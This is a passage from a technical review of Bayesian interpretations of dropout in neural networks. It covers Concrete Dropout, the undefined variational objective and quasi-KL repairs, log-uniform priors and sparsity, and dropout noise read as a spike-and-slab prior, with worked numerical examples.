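- There may be too little data for the size of the model, so that the KL term dominates. The entropy contributes up to 0.69 per unit, or about 2,800 for these 4,096 hidden units, and it is greatest at a drop rate of 0.5.
- The model may be misspecified. David MacKay had found in 1992 that a badly chosen prior could break the link between the evidence and the test error.
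- The terms of the ELBO that depend only on p may be wrong. Gal's KL condition covers only the gradient for the weights, so another prior could meet it with different terms in p.
- The drop rate may be part of the model, as it partly is under a spike-and-slab prior.

Gal had direct support for the first, because with a thousand times more data the ELBO and the test log likelihood rose together at τ = 10 as well. The third is the most awkward for anyone who wants to learn the drop rate. Ordinary dropout training ignores the terms that depend on p, but they determine the learned rate once training also adjusts p. In the one-weight case, only the entropy term keeps the drop rate above zero.

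### Concrete Dropout

Practitioners usually set the rate by grid search, and results can depend heavily on the choice. In *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019), a drop rate of 0.1 worked best for every architecture trained on CIFAR-10 but performed badly for an 18-layer network on the much larger ImageNet, where the rate had to be lowered to 0.05. If each layer has its own rate, the number of combinations to search grows exponentially with the number of layers. An agent that keeps collecting data would have to repeat the search after every new batch.

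In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) replaced the search over drop rates with gradient descent on the ELBO. They thank Osband for discussions that led to the work, and they concede the core of the objection. They describe a "degeneracy" in which a network with a fixed rate can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, even though it needs those weights to fit the data.

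Their objective is the negative ELBO divided by N. It contains the usual error and weight decay, plus an entropy term, −K H(p)/N, for each layer whose mask has K entries. The entropy term pushes the drop rate towards 0.5, more strongly in wide layers, and the likelihood pushes it towards zero as data accumulate. They used the prior from Gal's thesis that allows only numbers a computer can represent.

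Computing the gradient for p is harder than for the weights. A mask entry jumps between 0 and 1, so a small change in p usually leaves it unchanged and gives no gradient. The score-function estimator does not need a smooth function, but in early experiments its variance was unmanageable. Gal and colleagues therefore replaced each mask entry with a smooth approximation, called the Concrete distribution:

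z = sigmoid((log p − log(1 − p) + log u − log(1 − u)) / t).

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, the sigmoid function maps any number into that range, and t is a temperature, set to 0.1. If p = 0.9, then z is 1 to nine decimal places when u is 0.5, and 0.0006 when u is 0.05. z takes an intermediate value only when u is close to 0.1, and about 4% of the mask's entries fall between 0.1 and 0.9, so it behaves almost like an ordinary mask. But z changes smoothly with p when u is held fixed, so the pathwise estimator works for the drop rate as it does for the weights.

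The first experiment tested for the behaviour that Osband had found missing. The network had three hidden layers of 1,024 units, and its training sets held 10 to 10,000 points from a straight line with added noise of standard deviation 1. The learned drop rates started near 0.5 and fell as the data grew, as did the epistemic uncertainty. The noise estimate approached its true value of 1.

The change is in the right direction, but its size is doubtful. With 10,000 points the drop rates were still between 0.2 and 0.4, while an earlier run of the same experiment in Gal's thesis had ended between 0.1 and 0.2. The thesis's plot shows an epistemic standard deviation still above 0.5 at 10,000 points. A straight line fitted by least squares to 10,000 points has a standard error of about 0.014. The network isn't restricted to straight lines, so some excess is reasonable, but an excess this large looks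 like the effect in the 100-weight example, where the entropy of many units keeps the drop rate high.

Gal and colleagues compared Concrete Dropout's learned rates with hand-tuned dropout on nine of the UCI regression sets, using two hidden layers of 50 units. They describe the results as matching. After a final adjustment of the noise precision, Concrete Dropout had the better test log likelihood on four sets, with large gains on energy efficiency (−0.84 against −1.48) and yacht hydrodynamics (−0.77 against −1.37). It was worse on the other five, most clearly on concrete strength (−3.12 against −2.82). A deep Gaussian process had the best average rank. On MNIST, Concrete Dropout reached 98.6% accuracy, the same as with hand-tuned rates.

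The largest network labelled every pixel in photographs of road scenes and was scored on the percentage overlap between predicted and true regions. It scored 65.8 without dropout, 67.2 with a hand-tuned rate of 0.2 and 67.4 with learned rates, the last two measured with random masks at test time. The learned rates also gave better-calibrated probabilities and converged to nearly the same values from starting points between 0.05 and 0.5. The practical gain was time, because one training run replaced a search over models that take days to train.

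In most of these experiments the drop rate of the first layer fell to nearly zero. Practitioners had long used little or no dropout near the input, and Gal and colleagues count this agreement as evidence for the variational explanation of dropout. The evidence is modest, because a low rate on the input also follows from the fact that deleting inputs loses information. The results do count against one rival explanation, that dropout works because a fixed rate forces the weights towards zero, since networks whose rate could change did about as well as those with the best fixed rate.

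The last test returned to an agent that learns as it acts. The agent had to balance a pendulum on a moving cart, using a network to predict the effect of each push. With learned drop rates, both the rates and the epistemic uncertainty fell from episode to episode. The total reward was the same as with a fixed rate of 0.1, so the better-behaved uncertainty did not improve the agent's reward. Osband and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that Concrete Dropout improves the variational approximation as data accumulate, but added that it has no guarantee about how fast it converges or about its error relative to exact Bayesian inference.

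## 2017 to 2021: an undefined objective and a finite set of networks

Any guarantee about dropout's error relative to exact Bayesian inference would have to start from the variational objective, which is undefined for exact dropout. The ELBO contains the KL divergence from q to the prior, which is infinite if q gives positive probability to values that have zero probability under the prior. In the one-weight example, with exact masks and a keep probability of 0.5, q puts half its probability on 0 and half on the trained value m. A Gaussian prior gives both points zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite for every m.

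The divergence from q to the posterior is also infinite, because the posterior has no mass at single points either. The identity log p(y) = ELBO + KL then becomes −2.27 = −∞ + ∞ for every m, so the objective cannot be used to choose m. A deep network has the same problem, because its masks produce a huge but finite number of weight settings. Hron and colleagues raised this as one of their two main objections in 2018. The other concerns a second variational account of dropout, which uses Gaussian noise.

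### Narrow Gaussians and a grid of numbers

Gal and Ghahramani had avoided the problem by widening each point into a Gaussian of width σ, with σ around 10⁻³³. This makes the divergence finite, but it grows like log(1/σ) per weight as σ shrinks.

In his thesis, Gal changed the prior instead. Suppose a weight can take only values on a grid with spacing Δ, representing the numbers a computer can store, and the prior probability of each value is proportional to exp(−l²w²/2). Then 0 and m both have positive prior probability, and *Deep Insights* derives a finite divergence, which for one weight is

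KL(q ‖ prior) ≈ (p l²/2)m² − H(p) − log l + ½ log 2π + log(1/Δ).

The terms in m and p are the same as before. Gal pointed out that the formula does not depend on σ and described the new bound as tighter. But log(1/Δ) grows as the grid gets finer, just as log(1/σ) grows as the Gaussians get narrower. The table gives both divergences for the one-weight example with p = 0.5, m = 1 and l = 1.

| Width σ or spacing Δ | Narrow Gaussians | Grid |
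|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.36 | 2.78 |
| 0.01 | 3.66 | 5.08 |
| 10⁻³³ | 75.0 | 76.5 |

When the grid's spacing equals the Gaussians' width, the grid has the larger divergence. The bound is tighter only if the spacing is much larger than the width.

The formula also assumes even spacing, but floating-point numbers are denser near zero. If every double-precision number had a prior probability proportional to exp(−w²/2), about 99% of the prior's mass would lie within 0.001 of zero, which is nothing like a Gaussian.

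Neither repair allows the user to choose the length-scale l by maximising the ELBO. In the one-weight example with narrow Gaussians, the ELBO is −77.2 at m = 1 and l = 1. Setting m = 0 and l = 10³³ makes the prior and q identical, so the KL term vanishes and the ELBO rises to −2.9. Maximising the ELBO therefore favours a model whose weight is zero regardless of the data. The true log evidence is higher at l = 1 (−2.27) than at l = 10³³ (−2.92). The grid has the same defect, because a very large l puts all the prior's mass on the grid point at zero.

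The grid also gives no gradient for m, since a weight can only jump from one grid point to the next. Gal called for a "continuous relaxation" of the problem. Hron and colleagues object that he never specified the relaxation, and that defining it as whichever one gives the right gradient would make the argument circular. The two repairs are not strictly equivalent, because one treats the weights as real numbers and the other as points on a grid.

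### The quasi-KL divergence

Hron and colleagues showed that the two repairs nevertheless have a common limit. Both divergences grow without bound, but the growing part is the same for every q on finitely many points, so one can subtract it before taking the limit. For Gaussian noise of width σ on D weights, this part is −D log(σ√(2πe)), which is minus the entropy of the noise. What remains is the *quasi-KL divergence*,

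QKL(q ‖ prior) = E_q[log q(w) − log prior(w)].

It looks like the ordinary KL divergence, but q(w) is now the probability of a point, while prior(w) is a probability density. In the example it is 0.48. Subtracting the growing part from any entry in the table also leaves 0.48, to within rounding.

The quasi-KL gives the penalty (p l²/2)‖m‖² on each column of weights, so the objective has the same gradient as Gal and Ghahramani's and users can train as before. They no longer have to pick a width or a grid, and they can still estimate the objective by sampling. The proof doesn't need Gal and Ghahramani's assumption that the centres of the components are random vectors in a wide layer.

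If the target is the posterior instead of the prior, the quasi-KL splits into two parts:

QKL(q ‖ posterior) = KL(q ‖ posterior restricted to the points of q) − log Z.

Z is the sum of the posterior densities at those points. The first part measures how differently q and the posterior divide probability among the points, and the second, −log Z, is smaller when the posterior density at the points is higher. In the example the posterior is N(1, 1/2), with density 0.21 at 0 and 0.56 at 1. Dividing these densities by their sum gives the two points probabilities 0.27 and 0.73, while q gives each 0.5. The first part is 0.12, −log Z is 0.26, and the total is 0.38.

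An ordinary KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO cannot exceed the log evidence. The quasi-KL can be negative, because log Z is positive whenever the densities at the points add up to more than one. With 99 observations of 1 in the same model, the posterior is N(0.99, 0.01), with a peak density of 4.0. A q that always sets the weight to 0.99 then has a quasi-KL of −1.38, so the supposed lower bound is 1.38 above the log evidence. The quasi-KL also depends on the units. Measuring a weight in units 100 times smaller raises the quasi-KL by log 100, or 4.6.

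As a result, the objective cannot be used to compare models. With m = 0, q puts all its mass at one point, where the prior density is l/√(2π), so the quasi-bound rises without limit as l grows. Hron and colleagues suggest that this kind of bias may explain why practitioners have to choose the prior's settings by grid search on validation data.

Hron and colleagues give one example in which minimising the quasi-KL gives a sensible answer although the ordinary KL divergence is undefined. The target is a Gaussian in many dimensions, and q must be a Gaussian confined to a few directions. The best q lies along the directions in which the target varies most, as in principal component analysis. Even here, the objective has a local optimum for every choice of principal directions, 120 of them for three directions out of ten. The q in this example is also continuous, with adjustable directions and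 widths, whereas dropout's q has only m to adjust. Hron and colleagues leave open whether minimising the quasi-KL gives a sensible approximation to the posterior of a network.

### Gaussian noise and the log-uniform prior

The second variational account replaces the masks with continuous noise. Gaussian dropout multiplies each unit's output by a draw from N(1, s²), where s² = (1 − p)/p gives the noise the same relative variance as a mask with keep probability p. *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* interprets this noise as a distribution q in which each weight independently follows N(m, s²m²). For example, at p = 0.5, s² is 1, so a weight with m = 1 follows N(1, 1).

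Training with Gaussian dropout and no weight decay maximises the expected log likelihood. This is equivalent to maximising the ELBO only if the KL term does not change with m. Doubling m stretches q by a factor of two, which raises its entropy by log 2. The KL term therefore stays constant only if the average of −log prior(w) also rises by log 2, as it does when the prior density is proportional to 1/|w|. Kingma, Salimans and Welling, who devised the method, showed that this log-uniform prior is the only one that works.

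They also gave a practical motivation, which is that floating-point numbers with random bits roughly follow this distribution. The KL term can therefore be read as a limit on the number of significant digits that training stores in each weight. The limit is fixed when s² is fixed, and learning s² lets the data determine it. They capped s² at 1, which corresponds to a drop rate of 0.5, because training got stuck at larger values. On MNIST the learned rates did as well as or better than fixed ones at every network size. The gains were largest in small networks, where the learned rates fell. The best variant divided the KL term by three, which variational inference does not justify.

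However, the prior density 1/|w| is *improper*, meaning that its integral is infinite and it does not define a probability distribution. The integral is 2.3 between 0.1 and 1, and another 2.3 over each further factor of ten towards zero. With some improper priors, the likelihood still makes the posterior's total finite. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian*, proved that the posterior's total is infinite here if the likelihood is continuous and above zero where some weight equals zero. Networks with ReLU or sigmoid units and the usual likelihoods meet this condition.

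In the one-weight example, the likelihood of an observation of 2 is 0.054 at w = 0 and nearly the same for all small w. Each tenfold step towards zero adds about 0.12 to the integral on each side, and there are infinitely many steps, so the integral diverges. More data don't prevent this, because they lower the likelihood at zero without making it zero. There is therefore no proper posterior for q to approximate, and the posterior mean and most probable point are undefined.

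Cutting off the ends of the prior makes it proper. Neklyudov, Molchanov and colleagues (2017), in *Structured Bayesian Pruning via Log-Normal Multiplicative Noise*, did this for noise on whole units, arguing that a computer stores only a limited range of numbers anyway. Hron and colleagues (2018) replied that the answer then depends on the cut-offs. They considered a model with one weight w, in which the probability of a "yes" is 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), after a single "yes". Their formula gives a posterior mean of about 23 if |w| is limited to between 1/256 and 256, and about 134 if the limits are 1/2,048 and 2,048. Kingma and colleagues associate these ranges with single and double precision, so the choice of number format would change the posterior mean nearly sixfold.

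Ordinary Gaussian dropout multiplies all the weights leaving a unit by the same random number, so that column of weights always lies on the line through zero and m. A line has no area in the plane and no volume in higher dimensions, so the KL divergence is again undefined, even though q covers infinitely many points. One can avoid this by treating only the noise as random and m as an ordinary parameter, as Maeda did with masks, but then nothing regularises m.

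### What this does to the claims about sparsity

Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017), in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, had used the log-uniform prior to remove weights. They gave every weight its own noise variance s² and removed the cap at 1. The KL term falls as s² rises, so it favours more noise, while the likelihood term penalises noise in the weights that matter. For a useless weight, s² grows without limit, and the mean m shrinks to zero fast enough that the weight's variance s²m² also goes to zero. After training, they deleted every weight whose s² corresponded to a drop rate above 0.95.

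A small convolutional network for MNIST kept one weight in 280, and its error fell from 0.80% for the full network to 0.75%. A fully connected one kept one in 68, and its error rose from 1.64% to 1.92%. A 15-layer network for CIFAR-10 kept one in 48, and its error stayed at 7.3%. Networks with ordinary dropout memorised random labels, but the new method deleted every weight, leaving a network that predicted a constant.

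Molchanov and colleagues explained these results as a Bayesian form of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Automatic relevance determination, an older Bayesian method, also removes weights, but it can overfit because it adjusts the prior to the data. They argued that their method avoids this risk because its prior is fixed and training only improves the approximation to the posterior.

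The 2017 proof rules out this explanation by showing that there is no posterior to approximate. The measurements remain valid, because they are facts about the trained networks. Hron and colleagues compare the method to the lasso, a regression technique that sets many weights to zero by penalising their size, without any claim about a posterior. On this reading, the spread of q doesn't represent uncertainty, and the random-label result shows only that the penalty for precise weights exceeded the gain from memorising the labels. Dividing the KL term by three becomes ordinary tuning, because a penalty can have any strength. *The Flip Side of the Reweighted Coin* (2021) develops this non-Bayesian view by treating variational dropout as an adaptive form of dropout and computing the equivalent penalty on the weights.

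Kharitonov, Molchanov and Vetrov (2018), in *Variational Dropout via Empirical Bayes*, answered by changing the prior. They gave each weight a Gaussian prior with its own variance and chose that variance to maximise the ELBO. The best value is m² + s²m², which leaves a KL term of

½ log(1 + 1/s²)

per weight. This is 2.3 at s² = 0.01, 0.35 at s² = 1 and 0.02 at s² = 20, so it too favours noise. If s² is fixed, the term is constant and the objective is exactly that of Gaussian dropout with independent noise on each weight. The new method matched the old one closely, keeping one weight in 132 on MNIST against one in 136, and one in 34 on CIFAR-10 against one in 38, with slightly lower errors. *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (2018) proposed another replacement, which puts a prior on the settings of the prior and also reproduces Gaussian dropout at a fixed rate.

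With the prior of Kharitonov and colleagues, every posterior is proper, so the sparsity regains a Bayesian interpretation. But the method is automatic relevance determination, and Molchanov and colleagues had claimed to avoid that approach's risk of overfitting. The prior variance of a deleted weight is practically zero, and this value is fitted to the data rather than assumed beforehand. On CIFAR-10, Kharitonov and colleagues multiplied the KL term by 0.05 in both methods to prevent underfitting, so neither method optimised a true ELBO there.

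### 1,024 points in a regression with ten weights

Repairing the objective does not improve dropout's q. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) tested q on a model that sums ten evenly spaced bumps (radial basis functions), each multiplied by an unknown weight. They drew the true weights from N(0, 1) and added noise with a known standard deviation of 0.25 to the observations, so the exact posterior over the weights is a Gaussian with a known formula.

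Each of the ten weights is either kept or dropped, so dropout's q consists of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 points. None of them equals the true weights, so q gives the true model zero probability. The table shows the KL divergence from the exact posterior to each approximation, where lower is better. Variational inference minimises the divergence in the opposite direction.

| Approximation | KL from the exact posterior |
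|---|---|
| MAP estimate | infinite |
| MC dropout | infinite |
| Gaussian, independent weights | 3.19 |
| Structured Gaussian, rank 1 | 1.70 |
| Structured Gaussian, rank 2 | 3.80 |
| Structured Gaussian, rank 4 | 4.25 |
| Structured Gaussian, rank 10 | 0.84 |

The rank is the number of directions along which the structured Gaussian can represent correlations. With ten weights, the rank-10 version can match any Gaussian, including the exact posterior, so the remaining 0.84 must come from imperfect optimisation. Ranks 2 and 4 score worse than independent weights, and Le Folgoc and colleagues describe all the Gaussian approximations as performing similarly.

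Dropout's infinite score could be derived without an experiment, because any q on finitely many points gets one. Even 1,024 exact draws from the posterior would, although they would give good estimates of its mean and spread. The zero probability of the true weights is therefore a weak objection on its own. Dropout's points differ from such draws in their position, which the paper's second argument addresses.

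The trained vector m determines all 1,024 points, which are m itself and the copies of m with one or more entries set to zero. With two weights and m = (2, 1), the points are (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1). The exact posterior in the regression has a single mode, so Le Folgoc and colleagues call dropout's many modes a "design artefact" that reflects neither the model nor the data. As in Osband's linear network, the spread of the predictions depends on the size of the fitted values and on the drop rate, not on the number of observations. The extra modes don't help when the true posterior has several either, because they cannot be placed independently. *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (2025) makes this criticism of dropout in neural networks, whose true posteriors do have many modes.

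A distribution with many modes over the weights can still give predictions with a single mode. *Quantifying Model Uncertainty of Neural Network-based Turbulence Closures* (2024) suggests that this is probably true of MC dropout, because all the thinned networks share their weights. The effect of layer width supports this. Two units gave four separate predictions in the earlier example, but in a wide layer the sum of hundreds of small contributions, each switched on or off at random, has a nearly bell-shaped distribution.

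Le Folgoc and colleagues also suggest that dropout acts more like switching to a prior that favours sparse weights than like approximating the original posterior.

### Whether the weights matter

Defenders of approximate methods can reply that people use the weights only to make predictions. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights gives a different point in weight space but the same function, so two distributions over weights can be far apart and still give identical predictions. *Liberty or Depth* (2020) argues that the predictive distribution is what matters, and *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) argues that an accurate one requires neither samples from the posterior nor a faithful approximation to it. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), by Rudner, Chen, Gal and colleagues, treats the distribution over functions as the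 primary object and fits it directly.

The reply answers the objection that q gives zero probability to the true weights. It is weaker for Le Folgoc and colleagues' regression, where different weights give different functions, so q also gives the true function zero probability. The same is true of the one-weight model, where the prediction is the weight itself, and dropout's predictive mean there was half what it should be.

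The objective can still be undefined when inference moves from weights to functions. *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) shows that the KL divergence from a network to a Gaussian process prior is infinite in most relevant cases, because a network with finitely many weights can produce only a limited set of functions, and the Gaussian process gives that set zero probability. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) adds that a prior over functions is not necessarily easier to specify than one over weights, and finds it unsatisfactory to infer weights and then ignore what happens in weight space.

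Good predictions can also come from poor inference, as Deshpande and colleagues' straight-line example showed. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024), a thesis, therefore looks for approximations that improve both the ELBO and the predictions. Exact dropout cannot meet both criteria, because its ELBO is undefined and substituting the quasi-KL does not give a lower bound on the evidence. A user can reasonably defend MC dropout by its predictions alone, but can then no longer cite the variational derivation as a reason to trust its uncertainty, and has to measure that uncertainty directly.

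## 2015 to 2019: dropout noise as a prior, and the separation of model from inference

The repairs to the variational objective described so far all leave the random masks in the approximating distribution q. In *Unifying the Dropout Family Through Structured Shrinkage Priors* (2018), Nalisnick and Smyth argued that earlier Bayesian accounts of dropout tied the model to variational inference and so gave no guidance to anyone who uses MCMC. They proposed making the noise part of the prior on the weights instead. In 2019 they published a revised version with José Miguel Hernández-Lobato, *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior*.

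### A model without masks

MCMC needs only a prior and a likelihood, and in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation the dropout masks appear in neither. Running it on their model therefore gives the posterior of a network with Gaussian weights. In the one-weight example, the samples come from N(1, 1/2) at every drop rate, and none of them is zero.

The keep probability p can still affect the sampler in one way. If the user sets the weight decay λ first, the derivation implies a prior variance of p/(2Nτλ). With N = τ = 1 and λ = 0.25, that variance is 1 at p = 0.5 and 1.8 at p = 0.9. In the second case, a sampler would draw from N(1.29, 0.64). The drop rate then changes only the width of an ordinary Gaussian prior, and the samples never switch a unit off.

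A defender of the variational reading can answer that every variational method uses an approximating distribution q that MCMC does not need. Gal and Ghahramani do formally separate the model from the inference. The objection is strong if people value dropout for what the masks do rather than for how closely it approximates that network's posterior.

In *Pushing the bounds of dropout*, Melis, Blundell and colleagues (2018) argue that the restricted shape of the variational distribution q is an integral part of the model. A more flexible q could come closer to the posterior, which would be an improvement if q were merely an approximation. But they point out that it might also ruin the regularising effect for which people use dropout.

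In a talk on the 2019 paper, Nalisnick and colleagues said that a theory of dropout should also explain why researchers drop whole units instead of single weights, and how to design the noise for new kinds of network.

### Noise times a Gaussian weight

The construction goes back to the 2015 paper in which Nalisnick and colleagues identified Kuo and Mallick's regression model as a forerunner of dropout. Suppose a weight w has the prior N(0, σ₀²) and is multiplied by an independent random number z. For any fixed z, the product θ = zw follows N(0, z²σ₀²). When z is random, θ follows a *Gaussian scale mixture*, whose density is the average of N(0, z²σ₀²) over the distribution of z.

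In dropout, z is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the average has two terms:

prior(θ) = p N(0, σ₀²) + (1 − p) δ₀.

This is exactly a spike-and-slab prior.

The same step works inside a network. Dropout multiplies a unit's output h by z, and the next layer multiplies the result by the weight w. Since (zh)w = h(zw), the noise can be applied to the weight instead of the output. This leaves the sum that feeds the next unit unchanged before the nonlinearity is applied, so the step is exact for any depth and any nonlinearity.

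One z multiplies all the weights leaving a unit, so they are zeroed or kept together. For a unit with two outgoing weights and p = 0.5, under dropout's prior, both weights are zero half the time and both are drawn from the slab the other half. If each weight had its own z, as in DropConnect, both would be zero a quarter of the time, and exactly one would be zero half the time.

Nalisnick and Smyth connect dropout's shared mask on a unit's outgoing weights to automatic relevance determination, in which those weights share one random scale. If fitting the data shrinks that scale, the weights shrink together, which removes the unit from the model. Nalisnick and Smyth suggest that DropConnect never became as popular as dropout because it masks each weight separately. The evidence for this is mixed. In McClure and Kriegeskorte's experiments, masking units worked much better than masking weights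 on CIFAR-10, but slightly worse in a fully connected MNIST network.

Dropout's prior is the one Gal adopted in *Deep Insights*, with f = 1 − p and σ₀ = 1/l. Gal derived a new approximating distribution q for this prior, whereas Nalisnick and Smyth ask how ordinary dropout, with its fixed rate, relates to the model.

Other kinds of noise give other priors:

| Noise on the unit | Distribution of the weight's variance | Prior on each weight |
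|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli (dropout) | Bernoulli | Spike-and-slab |
| Gaussian | Chi-squared | Generalised hyperbolic |
| Rayleigh | Exponential | Laplace |
| Inverse Nakagami | Inverse gamma | Student-t |
| Half-Cauchy | No standard name | Horseshoe |

In the third row, for instance, the square of a Rayleigh variable has an exponential distribution, and a Gaussian with an exponentially distributed variance has a Laplace density. With standard settings that density is ½exp(−|θ|), and its MAP estimate is the lasso. The horseshoe prior has an infinitely high peak at zero and very heavy tails, so it shrinks small weights strongly and leaves large ones almost unchanged. The Gaussian row assumes noise centred at zero, but Gaussian dropout uses noise centred at one, whose square has a non-central chi-squared distribution.

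All these priors are proper distributions, so the proof that variational Gaussian dropout has no posterior does not apply to them. This no longer holds for dropout without weight decay, which corresponds to an infinitely wide slab. In the one-weight example, the probability that the weight is on is 0.07 with a slab of standard deviation 100 and 0.0007 with a slab of standard deviation 10,000. In the limit, exact inference switches the weight off with certainty, while dropout training without weight decay fits w = 2.

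### The penalty derived in 2015

Nalisnick and colleagues first used the scale mixture to work out what noise does to the weights. Instead of averaging over z, they fitted a scale to each unit by maximising the probability of the data, a procedure called type-II maximum likelihood. Apart from a term for the noise distribution itself, the best squared scale is the average over the unit's outgoing weights of the squared posterior mean plus the posterior variance. Substituting this back into the Gaussian prior gives, for a unit with d outgoing weights, a penalty of roughly

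d / (1 + V/S),

where S is the sum of the squared weights, V is the sum of their posterior variances, and σ₀ is 1. A unit with 100 outgoing weights pays 100 if V is zero and 25 if V is three times S. Training can therefore escape the penalty in two ways. It can shrink the weights to zero, or it can find weights that still work after random rescaling.

This led Nalisnick and colleagues to a rule for removing weights from a trained network. Their rule keeps weights whose variance is large compared with their mean, treating them as robust, while the usual rule removes them as noisy. In each of their experiments, they could delete at least 20% more of the parameters than the usual rule before the test error rose sharply.

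The analysis does not cover dropout itself, because it requires a derivative with respect to z, which does not exist when z can only be 0 or 1. Nalisnick and colleagues replaced this binary variable with a continuous one whose distribution favours values near 0 and 1, and cited experiments suggesting that their conclusions also apply to dropout.

### Training as a bound on the marginal MAP estimate

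The exact equivalence is between two ways of writing a prior. Linking dropout *training* to that prior takes another step, and this one involves an inequality. Nalisnick and Smyth treat w as the quantity to estimate and average over the masks. The *marginal MAP estimate* is the w that maximises

log p(w | y) = log prior(w) + log E_z[p(y | w, z)] − log p(y).

Here E_z is the average over masks drawn with keep probability p, and the last term does not depend on w. The average sits inside the logarithm, and computing it would require every possible mask. Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

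log E_z[p(y | w, z)] ≥ E_z[log p(y | w, z)].

Dropout training estimates the right-hand side by drawing a mask and computing the log likelihood. The Gaussian prior on w adds the penalty w²/(2σ₀²), which is weight decay. Dropout training thus maximises a lower bound on the marginal MAP objective.

Suppose the observation is y = 2, the input is 1, the weight is w = 2, p = 0.5 and the noise has variance 1. If the mask is on, the prediction is 2 and the log likelihood is −0.92. If it is off, the prediction is 0 and the log likelihood is −2.92. Dropout's objective is the average of these two log likelihoods, −1.92. The likelihoods are 0.399 and 0.054, and the logarithm of their average, 0.226, is −1.49, so dropout's objective is a lower bound that is too low by 0.43.

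Bayes' rule gives an exact expression for this gap. The posterior of the mask, given w and the data, is p(z | y, w) = p(y | w, z) p(z) / p(y | w), so

log p(y | w) − E_z[log p(y | w, z)] = E_z[log p(z) − log p(z | y, w)] = KL(prior of z ‖ posterior of z).

In the example, the posterior probability that the mask is on is 0.399/(0.399 + 0.054) = 0.88. The KL divergence from even odds to 0.88 is 0.43, which matches the gap. An observation of 2 is strong evidence that a weight of 2 is on, but dropout training still draws the mask with probability 0.5. The bound is tight only when the data carry no information about the mask.

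Maeda wrote down this bound in 2014, with q equal to the prior on masks. Dropout is therefore still variational inference when its noise is read as a prior, but the weights become point estimates instead of random variables, and the masks keep an approximating distribution that training never adjusts.

The looseness of the bound changes the fitted weight as well as the value of the objective. With a standard normal prior on w and an observation of 2, the marginal MAP estimate is 0.89, while the dropout objective peaks at 0.67. If the weight is still kept only half the time at prediction, dropout's mean prediction is 0.33, compared with an exact posterior mean of 0.66 under this spike-and-slab prior.

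Nalisnick and Smyth also consider where to put the noise when the objective averages logarithms. Sampling the scale inside the Gaussian prior describes the same model, but for dropout it produces a useless bound. Whenever the mask is off, the prior variance is zero, so any nonzero weight has density zero and the average logarithm is minus infinity. When the noise is in the network's computation instead, they show the gap is approximately half the variance of z times the squared slope of the log likelihood with respect to z. In the example, this approximation gives 0.5, close to the true 0.43.

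When dropout noise is treated as part of the prior, the weight decay has no factor p, whereas the variational derivation gives a penalty of (p l²/2)m². For a fixed λ, the two readings nevertheless give a weight the same prior variance. In the prior reading, the slab variance is 1/(2Nτλ), so the product zw has variance p/(2Nτλ), which is also the variance of the Gaussian prior in the variational reading. Only the spike-and-slab prior puts some of its mass at exactly zero.

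### One objective for several models

In Nalisnick and Smyth's model, as in Kuo and Mallick's regression, each unit has one unknown switch for the whole data set. Dropout's fresh mask for every example suggests a different model, in which each example has its own unknown mask. The dropout objective is the same for both:

E_z[Σₙ log p(yₙ | w, z)] = Σₙ E_z[log p(yₙ | w, z)].

It bounds a different log likelihood of the weight in each case. With a shared mask, the log likelihood is log E_z[Πₙ p(yₙ | w, z)], and with separate masks it is Σₙ log E_z[p(yₙ | w, z)]. The table gives both for two observations, again with w = 2 and p = 0.5.

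| Observations | Dropout objective | One mask for both | One mask for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | −3.84 | −2.51 | −2.97 |
| 2 and 0 | −3.84 | −3.84 | −2.97 |

Two observations of 2 fit the shared mask better, because a single switch that is on explains both. Observations of 2 and 0 fit separate masks better, because one switch can be on and the other off. The dropout objective is the same for all four combinations of data and model, so a user cannot tell from training which model the data support.

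Melis and colleagues extended this point to infinitely many models. They used Gal and Ghahramani's q, unchanged, as the model's distribution of the weights given the trained values, and obtained the same training loss as the variational derivation. They average over masks shared by the whole data set in the appendix and over a separate mask for each example elsewhere in the paper, and get the same bound both ways. They then showed that the loss also bounds the objectives of models that combine the thinned networks by a geometric mean, or by any mean between the geometric and the arithmetic. The deterministic network, with dropout off, is at the far end of this family.

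In the example with y = 2 and w = 2, the arithmetic mean over masks gives a log density of −1.49. The renormalised geometric mean is a Gaussian centred at 1, which gives −1.42. The single pass with scaled weights gives the same value because the model is linear. All three exceed the objective of −1.92.

Melis and colleagues argue that the deterministic network best matches the training objective because there is no gap between its own objective and the lower bound. Their measurements on training data support this. They trained a language model with dropout on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, then lowered the drop rate only at evaluation. Cross-entropy on the training set (lower is better) fell steadily from 2.878 at the full rate to 2.731 with dropout off.

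On new data the ranking depended on the task. On MNIST, the deterministic network had a prediction error of 0.070, and the arithmetic average over masks had 0.100. On validation text from the Penn Treebank, the arithmetic average with slightly reduced drop rates did best, at 4.061 against 4.110 for the deterministic network. Melis and colleagues traced this advantage to smoothing, because averaging raises the probabilities of rare words, which the deterministic network puts too low. A single adjustment that flattens the deterministic network's probabilities reduced its perplexity, another measure of prediction error, from 60.9 to 57.5, and the best averaged version reached 57.1. This left little of the benefit of random masks for posterior uncertainty to explain.

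Any interpretation that starts from the training loss has this ambiguity, including the variational one. Dropout's objective bounds the marginal MAP objective of a spike-and-slab model, but this is a property of the model and is not evidence that a trained dropout network fits that model better than the others.

The same difficulty arose in research on data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped or flipped images. In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) compared models that average a network's class probabilities over all possible crops with models that average its raw scores. With one random crop per image, the two models have identical training objectives. Averaging over several crops before taking the logarithm makes the objectives differ and gives tighter bounds, and the resulting networks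 differed noticeably in performance. A dropout mask plays the same role as a random crop, so drawing several masks per example should distinguish the models in the same way.

### A posterior for masks that never learn
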